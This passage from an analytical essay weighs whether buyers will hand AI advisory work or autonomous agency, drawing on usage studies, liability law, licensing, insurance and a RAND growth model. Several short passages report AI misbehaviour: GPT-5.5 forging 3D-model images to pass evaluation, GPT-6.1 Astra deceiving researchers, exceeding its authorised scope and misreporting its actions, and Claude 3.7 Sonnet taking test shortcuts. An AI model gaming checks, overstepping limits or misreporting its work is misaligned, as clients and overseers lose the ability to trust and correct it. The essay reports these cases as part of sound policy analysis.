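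Both products sell. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2024 that Google Maps had passed two billion monthly users. In April 2025 it reported that its driverless taxi company, Waymo, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, up from 50,000 in May 2024. That is nearly two thousand monthly Maps users for every driverless ride in a month. The ratio has surely fallen as Waymo has expanded, but Waymo would have to grow enormously to reverse it.

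Most users of Maps are not choosing between it and a driverless taxi. They live where no driverless taxi operates, or they are walking, or they own a car and will need it when they arrive. Following directions costs almost nothing for someone who is already driving, so a $20 ride would have to offer more than getting them there. The number of people who use route finders is therefore weak evidence that they prefer advice to action.

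Ride-hailing is a fairer comparison. An Uber driver usually follows a route finder, so the passenger buys the combination of a tool and a person, while a Waymo passenger buys the same journey from an agent. The price-comparison company Obi found that San Francisco fares in spring 2025 averaged $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some passengers evidently valued the ride more without a driver, which supports step 3 more strongly than the demand argument needs, since an agent could win customers just by costing less. Tips for human drivers narrow the gap, though, and some of those passengers were paying for the novelty. Taxis had also sold the same outcome for a century before driverless cars, so Branwen's traveller, who wants to reach the destination without driving, never needed AI for it.

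Car owners can also pay for a car that does most of the driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and follows the route while the owner watches the road. In October 2025 the company's finance chief said that owners had paid for it on only about 12% of the fleet. The low figure fits the break-even rule, since a machine that acts but needs constant supervision saves its owner little. The system doesn't provide the free time that would make a driverless journey most valuable, and at the time it cost $8,000 or $99 a month. The figure is therefore weak evidence that most people are content with directions.

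### Asking, doing and delegating

Chatbots give both advice and finished work, so their records show what people choose when one product offers several kinds of help. The largest study of ChatGPT, which the company's economists carried out with David Deming of Harvard, covered 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans up to mid-2025. As OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports, they sorted messages into three groups:

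| Group | Share of messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 49% | Seeking information or advice |
| Doing | 40% | Drafting text, planning, programming |
| Expressing | 11% | Personal reflection, exploration and play |

Asking was growing, and users rated the answers highly. OpenAI concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. Hundreds of millions of people returned every week to a product that mainly gave advice, which is good evidence that advice is more than a poor substitute for action.

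The 40% in the second group does not measure demand for agents. A person who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to their landlord receives a letter, which they can send, change or delete. Writing was the most common task at work, and a draft is an output, like a route. In the period studied, ChatGPT could explain how to dispute a parking fine, but for most users it couldn't submit the dispute. Because the study looked at what people wanted from an assistant that mostly produced text, it leaves open what they would delegate to one that could do more.

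Anthropic's figures are more recent and cover products that can do more. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork produced an identifiable output. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The company counted any explanation or piece of advice as an output, so almost every useful conversation would qualify, and the 93% is weaker support for the argument than it sounds. The finer categories are more informative, with conversational answers and written documents each accounting for about a third of use.

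The Economic Index also divides use into augmentation, in which a person and Claude work together, and automation, in which the person contributes little after giving the instruction. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November. Use did not shift toward automation over those months, even though the models improved.

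Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegate far more to it than people who use the website. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of these businesses' use was automation, compared with about 50% on the website. The businesses' share later fell sharply, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified, so it is poor evidence that businesses were losing interest in automation.

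Automation in this sense is a long way from agency. Anthropic's examples of automated requests include "translate this document" and a request to edit an email, followed by one to make it more casual. A retailer whose software sends Claude ten thousand product descriptions to translate overnight has completely automated the translation, but Claude has only produced text. The 77% is strong evidence that businesses want to produce outputs without involving people. It would support step 3 only to the extent that the software also acts on those outputs without anyone looking at them, which the figure doesn't measure.

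Surveys provide more direct evidence of what people want. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described some form of collaboration in which people still had meaningful work. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The groups overlap, and the hopes are compatible, since an accountant may want to stop matching receipts but keep advising clients. The roughly 9,700 respondents are unlike the general public, as about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women. Because they use AI frequently, they are probably more willing than most people to delegate to it, which makes their hope for collaboration more telling.

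### Freelance work delivered as a file

Clients who hire freelancers online usually order work that can be delivered as a file. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 such projects, including architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analyses. The AI receives the client's brief and the input files that a professional used. Human evaluators judge the AI successful if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

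The evaluators judge only what the AI delivers, so they can accept a floor plan that nobody builds or a game that nobody buys. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, where the client is paying for a website to appear higher in search results. They also excluded jobs that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. The result is hardest to separate from the deliverable in work like this, so the index can't measure what share of freelance clients want results. It does show that clients can order many kinds of paid work as an output. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, and the professionals charged almost $144,000 for them.

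AI could do very little of this in October 2025, when the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists later scores of 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then 16.1% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By November the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the next-best model in its table reached 21.3%.

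Part of the improvement up to July came from a new way of organising the work. One AI carries out the project, and a second inspects the result as a demanding client would. The second AI opens the files, takes screenshots, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until it finds nothing more to correct or the budget runs out. The budget limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The median professional charged $200.

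These systems work as agents. They had up to 24 hours and the use of a computer, and nobody approved their steps along the way. But they deliver a file, and the client decides what to do with it. A buyer can therefore save most of the labour in a project without letting the AI send, publish or buy anything. This weakens one route to step 3. Clients do prefer an AI that does the whole job to one that suggests how to do it, but for much freelance work the whole job ends at delivery.

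Checking costs little, which is another reason to keep a person at that point. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge work that had taken a professional an average of 28.9 hours. Under the break-even rule, a client who stopped checking would save a few dollars but accept every bad file, and more than half the files would be bad even with the best model of November 2026. Real clients may need longer than the evaluators, who could compare the work with the professional's version and had a 20-minute limit. Mazeika and colleagues also expect evaluators to agree less often as AI produces more complex work, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations. Even if checking took ten times as long, it would still be cheap compared with the work itself.

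Even when a client buys only files, an AI that succeeds when its work is accepted can gain from making bad work look good. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem in models that learn from human raters. In one project from the July tests, GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of a three-dimensional model, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the model and examining its geometry. Checking the work therefore protects the client only if whoever does it knows what to look for. AI judges were also easily misled, and overestimated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold.

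Freelance projects also come with a more complete brief than most employees ever get. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none of them met the group's standard for an employee. An AI can complete many freelance projects and still be a poor replacement for someone who knows what the organisation is trying to do. Employers who want to replace such a person with AI would have to wait, or supply the missing judgement themselves.

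### Users, money and autonomy

Figures about AI use can measure how many people use a product, how much they spend on it or how much it does on its own. Writers on both sides of the demand argument sometimes confuse these measures.

The number of users is a poor measure of revenue. Drivers pay nothing for Google Maps, while passengers in driverless taxis pay a fare. At the average San Francisco price, 250,000 rides would bring in about $5 million a week from a tiny fraction of the number of people who use Maps. A company deciding what to build next may care more about the fares. Counts of completed work have the same problem. In the first test of the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, $1,720 out of $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 2.1%, but Sonnet's projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

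Conversations vary in size as much as projects do. Anthropic measures computing use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations, one that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Building one app takes roughly as much computing as fifteen explanations. Counting conversations suggests that people mostly want explanations, but demand for things that Claude builds looks far larger when measured in tokens.

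Higher spending on AI can come with more human involvement. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of highly paid occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the tasks of low-paid ones. Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn in these conversations, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. If buyers mainly wanted to replace people whose time is expensive, as the break-even rule would suggest for equally reliable AI, these users should have taken fewer turns. They probably stayed involved because mistakes in such work are also expensive, or because Claude couldn't yet do it alone.

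Autonomy itself has two parts, which the following examples separate:

| | The AI hands over an output | The AI acts on the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI makes few decisions** | Translating a contract | Sending a fixed reminder on a set date |
| **The AI makes many decisions** | Building a website from one sentence | Driving a passenger across a city |

Anthropic's autonomy ratings measure how many decisions Claude makes. Websites, games and presentations rank near the top because Claude has to choose among many possible designs, but a person can still decide whether to use the finished product. Higher ratings would show that people trust AI with more of the work of making things, but the ratings could rise without any increase in AI that acts on people's behalf.

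People also delegate more in some products than in others. The median conversation that produces a blog post in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of discussion. The requests in Claude Code are similar, but the median session that produces a blog post there has a single instruction from a person. This is partly because Claude Code more often runs on Anthropic's most capable models, but a gap in autonomy remained when the company compared sessions that used the same model. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code. Using a product designed for delegation may also lead people to delegate more, in which case sellers are partly creating the demand that they report.

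Personal agents, which run errands for an individual, would be the best test of what consumers will hand over to AI. OpenAI offers one called Dots, and Meta offers one called Muse. Sign-ups reflect curiosity and access, since a person can open an account, ask for restaurant suggestions and never let the agent book a table. Revenue is hard to interpret where a subscription also pays for a chatbot. A better measure would be the share of errands that users let the agent finish without approving the last step, broken down by how much money a mistake could lose or how much embarrassment it could cause. If the demand argument is right, this share will rise as the agents become more reliable, starting with small purchases and routine messages.

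To get the most value from AI, businesses may need to do more than buy better outputs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the greatest value often came from reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A firm that only adds an AI-written report to each manager's inbox keeps all its old steps and gives its managers more to read.

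Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for employees outside technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have begun to build tools that summarise what the agents are doing, and to monitor the whole process instead of each result. Checking one file against its brief takes minutes, but the time adds up over many files. When nobody has time to check the outputs, a company loses human control over them, even if it never decided to buy an agent that acts alone.

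## What keeps buyers from letting AI act alone

Most of the IT buyers in BCG's survey wanted agents that were only partly autonomous. Many probably feared mistakes, and that fear should ease as models improve. But buyers must also consider who pays for a mistake, whether the law lets a machine make the decision, and whether anyone could work out afterwards what the agent had done. Better models don't automatically remove these obstacles, and they make some of them worse.

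### Who pays when an agent errs

A person who acts on bad advice usually takes much of the blame. In 2023, two New York lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 because lawyers have a duty to check what they file.

A business that passes AI advice straight to the public has less protection. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had only answered a question, so limiting AI to advice doesn't by itself protect a company from liability. In the Avianca case, though, it was easy to say who was at fault because a professional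 was supposed to check ChatGPT's work before it reached the court, and nobody has that role when an agent acts alone.

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* imagines how hard it could be to assign blame when AI acts alone. In 2030, someone taps "Yes" when an AI offers to speed up their home internet. The AI starts copies of itself, which consult several other companies' systems, and reports that it can improve the connection by 60%. The user declines to look at the technical details. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using neighbours' connections, including a defence contractor's. The main AI systems all report that they followed the user's instructions, some of the others no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved this. If a tool had listed the proposed settings and left the user to enter them, the user might still have broken the law, but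 a court would have known who made the change.

Existing liability rules fit AI agents badly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that the law seldom makes people pay for harm they couldn't foresee or avoid. Someone who hires a human agent is normally liable only for what the agent had real or apparent authority to do. The limits of that authority are fairly clear when a firm tells an AI to reorder printer paper, but not when it tells the AI to "go make $1 million", and the firm can then more plausibly say that it never expected the harmful step. Liability could therefore restrain buyers less as their instructions become broader, leaving victims to bear the loss. But for now, a cautious firm that can't tell whether it would have to pay has a reason to keep a person involved.

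Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could assign responsibility for what an AI agent does. It could require a person or company to register each agent and answer for everything it does, or it could treat agents as legal persons with assets that a court can seize. *How to Count AIs* develops the second idea into an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run. Every action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the corporation, so a victim would know whom to sue. The AIs would need the corporation's money and computing power for their own goals, which would give them a reason to avoid having to pay damages. The owners could still be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But if they otherwise risked only what they had put into the corporation, they might delegate more than they would with their whole business at stake.

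Insurance can turn an unpredictable loss into a regular cost, but insurers are wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These clauses can also apply to bad AI advice, so they don't particularly favour tools over agents. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI errors, and they should be able to price common mistakes more accurately as they collect more records.

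Rare failures are harder to insure when they affect many clients at once. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent may make the same mistake. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in most years. If a single flaw would hit every firm at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Liability should therefore restrain buyers less in routine work, where better AI means fewer claims, but continue to restrain them where many rely on one model.

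### When the law requires a human to decide

Licensing rules can require a person's involvement even when the break-even rule favours an agent. For example, a company sued in a US federal court can't represent itself. It has to hire a licensed lawyer, who must sign each filing and thereby certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Even if an AI drafted defences so reliably that the company would save $1,000 by leaving the lawyer out, the company still couldn't file without one.

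The lawyer's role can shrink a great deal without any change in the law, because the rule guarantees that a lawyer signs the filing but not that the lawyer checks it closely. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend five hours on a filing, for which the client paid $2,000. If the lawyer now reads the AI's draft for fifteen minutes and signs it, the client pays $100. Penalties like the one in the Avianca case give lawyers a reason to read carefully, but as AI drafts improve, lawyers will find fewer errors and clients will be less willing to pay them to look.

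Licensing can also block tools. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to use an earpiece to have an AI tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. The AI would only have given advice, but the company's founder dropped the plan after state bar officials warned of prosecution. A rule that reserves advice for a profession restricts both agents and tools, so it doesn't steer the market toward tools.

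In medicine, a licensed prescriber normally has to authorise the renewal of a prescription, such as one for blood pressure pills, even if software has checked the patient's record and found no problem. The US state of Utah relaxed this requirement in January 2026, when it began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines by itself. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can proceed without them. The pilot excludes riskier drugs, such as those for pain. Utah has thus removed the doctor first where the decision is routine and a mistake is relatively unlikely to do serious harm, much as a buyer following the break-even rule would.

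A rule that gives a professional the last word can eventually make decisions less accurate. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which several decision-makers review a yes-or-no choice in turn. Each reviewer's score is the chance of correcting an existing error divided by the chance of introducing a new one, and those with higher scores should decide later. Suppose a doctor corrects 60% of wrong decisions but changes 4% of right ones to wrong, for a score of 15, while an AI corrects 50% and changes 2%, for a score of 25. If a fifth of the initial decisions are wrong, 8.2% of final decisions are wrong when the doctor goes last and 7.4% when the AI does. The doctor's review reduces errors in either order.

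Licensing laws still apply as AI improves, but they become more expensive to keep, which gives buyers and sellers more reason to lobby against them. The licensed professions have an obvious interest in keeping them. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that governments may license the agents themselves in fields like law and finance. Regulators would then ask whether an approved system made the decision, rather than whether a human did.

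### Firms that let AI advise but not act

Firms still keep AI from making many decisions that need no licence. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* that model capability is no longer the main reason. They describe three stages of adoption, using shopping as an example. At first, an AI suggests products and the customer chooses. Then the customer delegates a defined task, such as finding a flight under $500. In the last stage, a personal agent continuously anticipates the customer's needs, negotiates with sellers' agents, and may commit to a purchase.

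Rothschild and colleagues expect most firms to confine agents to "assistive or advisory roles" until monitoring, evaluation, incident procedures and liability rules become routine. Before a firm gives an agent real authority, it needs a way to inspect what the agent did and some remedy if things go wrong. The firm's own systems are also an obstacle, because much business software is designed for a person to read the screen and fill in the form, and untidy data makes an agent's errors more likely. Managers with revenue targets would rather speed up the existing process than pay to rebuild it.

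The paper is an essay by researchers at Microsoft and has no data on how many firms restrict their agents or why. But Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has little commercial reason to predict that most customers will hold back, and the prediction also fits BCG's survey. Customer service is a partial exception, because firms already let agents answer customers and carry out defined procedures there. This may be because a conversation leaves a transcript, so a manager can see what happened, and the stakes are usually low enough for the firm to put mistakes right.

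A more capable model may cope better with bad data, but it can't by itself supply a reliable record of its actions or an agreement about who pays. Firms and governments have to create those, and this restraint will fade only as quickly as they do so. Rothschild and colleagues don't expect the delay to last. They write that the second stage is stable only without competitive pressure. Sooner or later a new firm with no old systems to protect will show that a business rebuilt around agents works better, and established firms will have to follow.

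### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Buyers can only delegate to agents that someone is willing to sell. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the release in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the new model to be much better at completing tasks without human help, but that in internal tests it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

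Customers would also have had reasons to avoid such a model. A firm that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to open the payroll system as well. If the agent then misreports what it did, the firm can't estimate the risk of leaving it unsupervised. OpenAI's restraint therefore partly served its commercial interest. Like the shortcuts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took in programming tests, the behaviour arose without any demand from buyers.

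This is the clearest case of a restraint that can grow with capability. The model that was supposed to need less help was also worse at keeping to its task, and if that pattern continues, a developer with a fixed standard will hold back more models. But OpenAI stayed in the market for agents after the cancellation. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A seller's restraint also protects only its own customers. If a rival had released a similar model under lower standards, buyers who cared mainly about speed could have switched to it.

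### Harm to strangers and the draft SAFE AI Act

All these restraints work poorly when the people who suffer from an agent's mistakes are neither its buyer nor its seller. A firm might spend $5 to have an employee check each change an AI proposes to its computer network. Suppose skipping the check adds a 1% chance of a fault that costs the firm $200 and other people on the network $800. The firm then skips the check, because doing so saves it $5 per change and costs it only $2 on average. But the average cost to the firm and the others combined is $10, which is more than the $5 saved.

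The firm would stop checking once the added risk fell below 2.5%. If it had to count the strangers' losses too, it would wait until the risk fell below 0.5%. Between those two figures, a buyer who ignores harm to others gives an AI more autonomy than society should want. Improving the AI eventually solves this problem in the example, because below 0.5% dropping the check is best even with the strangers' losses counted. How much damage the AI does before then depends on how quickly it improves and how many firms use it.

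Lawmakers in the United States have proposed closing the gap by making developers pay. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft "CLAIM Act", which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the developer of the network agent had to cover the $800, it would need to charge about $8 more for each unchecked change. The firm would then do better to keep its employee. It could still drop the check once the AI became reliable enough, so this kind of liability would only delay delegation.

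The SAFE AI Act isn't law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) set out the plan on 19 November for its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican. The plan included civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. By 4 December the sponsors had produced a discussion draft, which they circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious federal bills on advanced AI that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft from Senate negotiators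 would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care but would have overridden state AI laws.

Making the developer liable also has drawbacks. The developer often can't see how a buyer uses its model, and a buyer who knows that somebody else will pay has less reason to be careful. A court would also have to decide whether an action was "unintended" when the buyer's instruction was as vague as "improve our network". A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the worst accidents. The emergency powers in the draft are better suited to those accidents because they don't depend on anybody being able to pay afterwards.

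### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control

The best-known case that restraints like these will hold is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton University. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but at a pace that institutions set.

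"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from getting people to change how they work. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Usage has risen a great deal since then, but trying a product is still different from reorganising work around it.

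Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can do serious harm. Their example is a program from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" what doctors already suspected. The program only gave warnings, but if hospitals had let it decide whom to treat, its errors would have reached patients directly. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators slow to trust the next system.

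But they don't want a person to approve every action. They predict that in most settings the reviewer would end up approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor would win the business. They prefer controls that engineers already use elsewhere, including audits, real-time monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, access limited to what a task requires, and actions that people can reverse. On this view, people would increasingly specify what AI systems should do and watch over them, much as factory workers now supervise machines.

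Under the definitions used here, many of the systems that Narayanan and Kapoor call tools are therefore agent AIs. Their essay accepts much of step 3 and offers little support for the hope of keeping AI purely advisory. They disagree with the more alarming versions of the demand argument over step 5. They think buyers will want agents with limited powers, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

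Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that the market rewards caution is driverless cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for careful deployment, pulled ahead of more aggressive rivals. Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures, and Cruise closed after losing its licence. They believe safety caused much of this difference. But this is a small sample, and Cruise's decisive setback came from a regulator rather than the market. Crashes on public streets are also unusually visible. If a careless accounting agent slightly overcharged thousands of people, most might never notice.

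Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects. They criticise some obstacles, including bans on AI legal advice and resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want to find out whether drug trials could be faster. People who think institutions should set the pace may therefore work to remove some of the barriers that now keep AI in an advisory role.

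### Delay under competition

One reply is that a slow start doesn't show where a technology will end up. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar in kind to earlier inventions. Electric motors never became able to run the factory. If AI can eventually supervise the work as well as do it, the history of electricity is useful for estimating how long the change might take, but not very useful for predicting which jobs will be left for people.

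A delay doesn't refute the demand argument, since Branwen already conceded that law and fear of disaster might hold agents back while the incentive remained. A thirty-year barrier would still matter a lot to people living through it, and it would give researchers time to make agents safer. But someone has to maintain the barrier as the gains from removing it grow. Firms can't move their lawsuits abroad, but they can have agents in countries with looser rules do other work, such as accounting.

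Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can lead companies to neglect safety. They cite American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where companies cut corners because the harm fell on workers or customers. They say these races to cut corners ended once regulation held the companies responsible, and they expect the same remedy to work for AI, one industry at a time. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where Branwen found some of the strongest pressure to remove people from decisions and where no regulator has authority over the rivals. They also acknowledge an exception, since a company whose agent controls almost every consumer device could do catastrophic damage before lawsuits or lost customers put it out of business.

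## A model of the growth lost by keeping AI a tool

A government that kept AI in an advisory role would probably give up some economic growth. Tobias Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much. It cites Branwen for the view that agents are economically superior to tools. It compares two imagined economies, both extremes meant to mark the limits of what could happen.

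### Tool World and Agent World

In Tool World, AI helps people but never works without them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as an average person, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computers. Both economies start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology. They produce output as follows:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

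Y is output, or GDP. K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, and ranges from 1 to 10. α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and Sytsma sets it at the standard value of 0.35. If an economy with 100 million workers adds 50 million agents, each able to replace two workers, its effective workforce doubles. Output then rises by 57% before any increase in physical capital.

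The number of agents depends on computing hardware:

N = χC

C is the stock of hardware, and χ is the number of full-time agents that one unit of it can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. This rise represents agents helping to copy and improve themselves.

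Investment therefore raises output much more in Agent World. Doubling the machines in Tool World raises output by only 27%, because the number of people stays the same. Once agents far outnumber people in Agent World, doubling both machines and computers almost doubles output, and a fixed share of that output then buys almost twice as much new equipment.

Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

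R is the amount of research effort. λ is a constant that makes technology grow by 0.9% in the first year. φ, which starts at 0.45, describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Because φ is below 1, keeping technology growing at a steady percentage takes more and more research. (The report also says that a higher φ makes ideas harder to find, which would require a minus sign in the exponent. Growth slows without extra research under either sign.)

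Research effort differs between the two worlds:

Tool World: R = (1 + t) × S

Agent World: R = S + pM

S is the number of human researchers, and M is the number of AI researchers. An AI assistant makes each human researcher more productive by a fraction t, where t is between 0.1 and 0.9. An AI researcher does the work of p people, where p is between 1 and 20.

### A thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations, using Latin hypercube sampling to spread the values evenly across each range. Each run simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045.

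| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's, and the median difference was 2.6 points. By 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, which the report elsewhere rounds to "three times" and "nearly four times".

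The typical difference was much smaller. If two economies grew at the median rates for 20 years, one would end up about 1.7 times as large as the other. A few runs with explosive growth raise the average greatly. If Agent World finished a thousand times larger in just one of 1,000 runs, that run would add 1 to the average.

Tool World finished ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In these runs, agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The research formulas may also contribute to Tool World's lead, since they give human researchers AI assistants only in Tool World.

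To find out which inputs mattered most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from them, then shuffled each one in turn to see how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of hardware, χ, mattered most. The share of GDP spent on hardware and the research productivity of agents also mattered a lot. This ranking partly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose, because χ varies by a factor of 1,000 and ω only by a factor of 10. Sytsma acknowledges having no direct evidence for χ, so the size of the gap depends heavily on an unmeasured number.

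The results are also very sensitive to φ, which can shift slightly in the model as agents take over research. Changing the size of that shift by 0.01 can move the growth gap by nearly a percentage point, and by up to three points at the extremes.

### When agents do only part of the research

Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they made up 90% or more, the report puts its growth advantage by 2045 at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year in different passages. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

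Some of this jump is simple arithmetic. Suppose the number of human researchers is fixed and each agent is as productive as one person. When agents make up a quarter of the research workforce, total research effort is 1.33 times what the people could do alone. At half it is twice as much, and at 90% it is ten times. The runs where agents dominate research also usually have cheap agents and plenty of hardware, so they have many agents in ordinary jobs too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a country with agents in half its research jobs could get the same boom just by raising that share to 90%.

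*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research an economy could do while some tasks still need people:

maximum research capacity = L × (1 − q)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is human research labour, q is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. This limit applies even with unlimited computing power because the remaining human work determines it, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises the limit to four times L, and AI that can do 90% raises it to a hundred times L.

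Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point with the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the steps in such work. A country that had automated most of its research would therefore face the same pressure as the leading AI companies to remove the last people from that research.

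### How much of the gap is assumed

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead "unsurprising" because the model assumes that Tool World's human population, which grows by only 0.5–0.7% a year, holds back its economy. The simulations estimate how much an economy gains by escaping this assumed limit.

The equations also leave out much of what tools can do. AI doesn't appear in Tool World's production formula, so it raises output only by helping researchers make discoveries. In the model, software that let every accountant do twice as much work would add nothing directly to GDP. This helps explain why Tool World grows only 0.2 points faster than an economy without AI.

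Tool World excludes many systems that count as tool AI in the sense used here, such as those that complete freelance projects and hand over a file. Only people can do such work in Tool World. An economy that let AI produce finished work but left people to act on it could therefore grow faster than Tool World. Some of the growth that the model attributes to agents comes from automating the production of outputs.

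Agent World's production formula, in turn, favors agents by treating them as perfect substitutes for people, so a large enough supply of agents can make up for any shortage of people. Sytsma accepts that growth would probably be much lower if production needed both, because the human workforce would then limit growth in Agent World as well.

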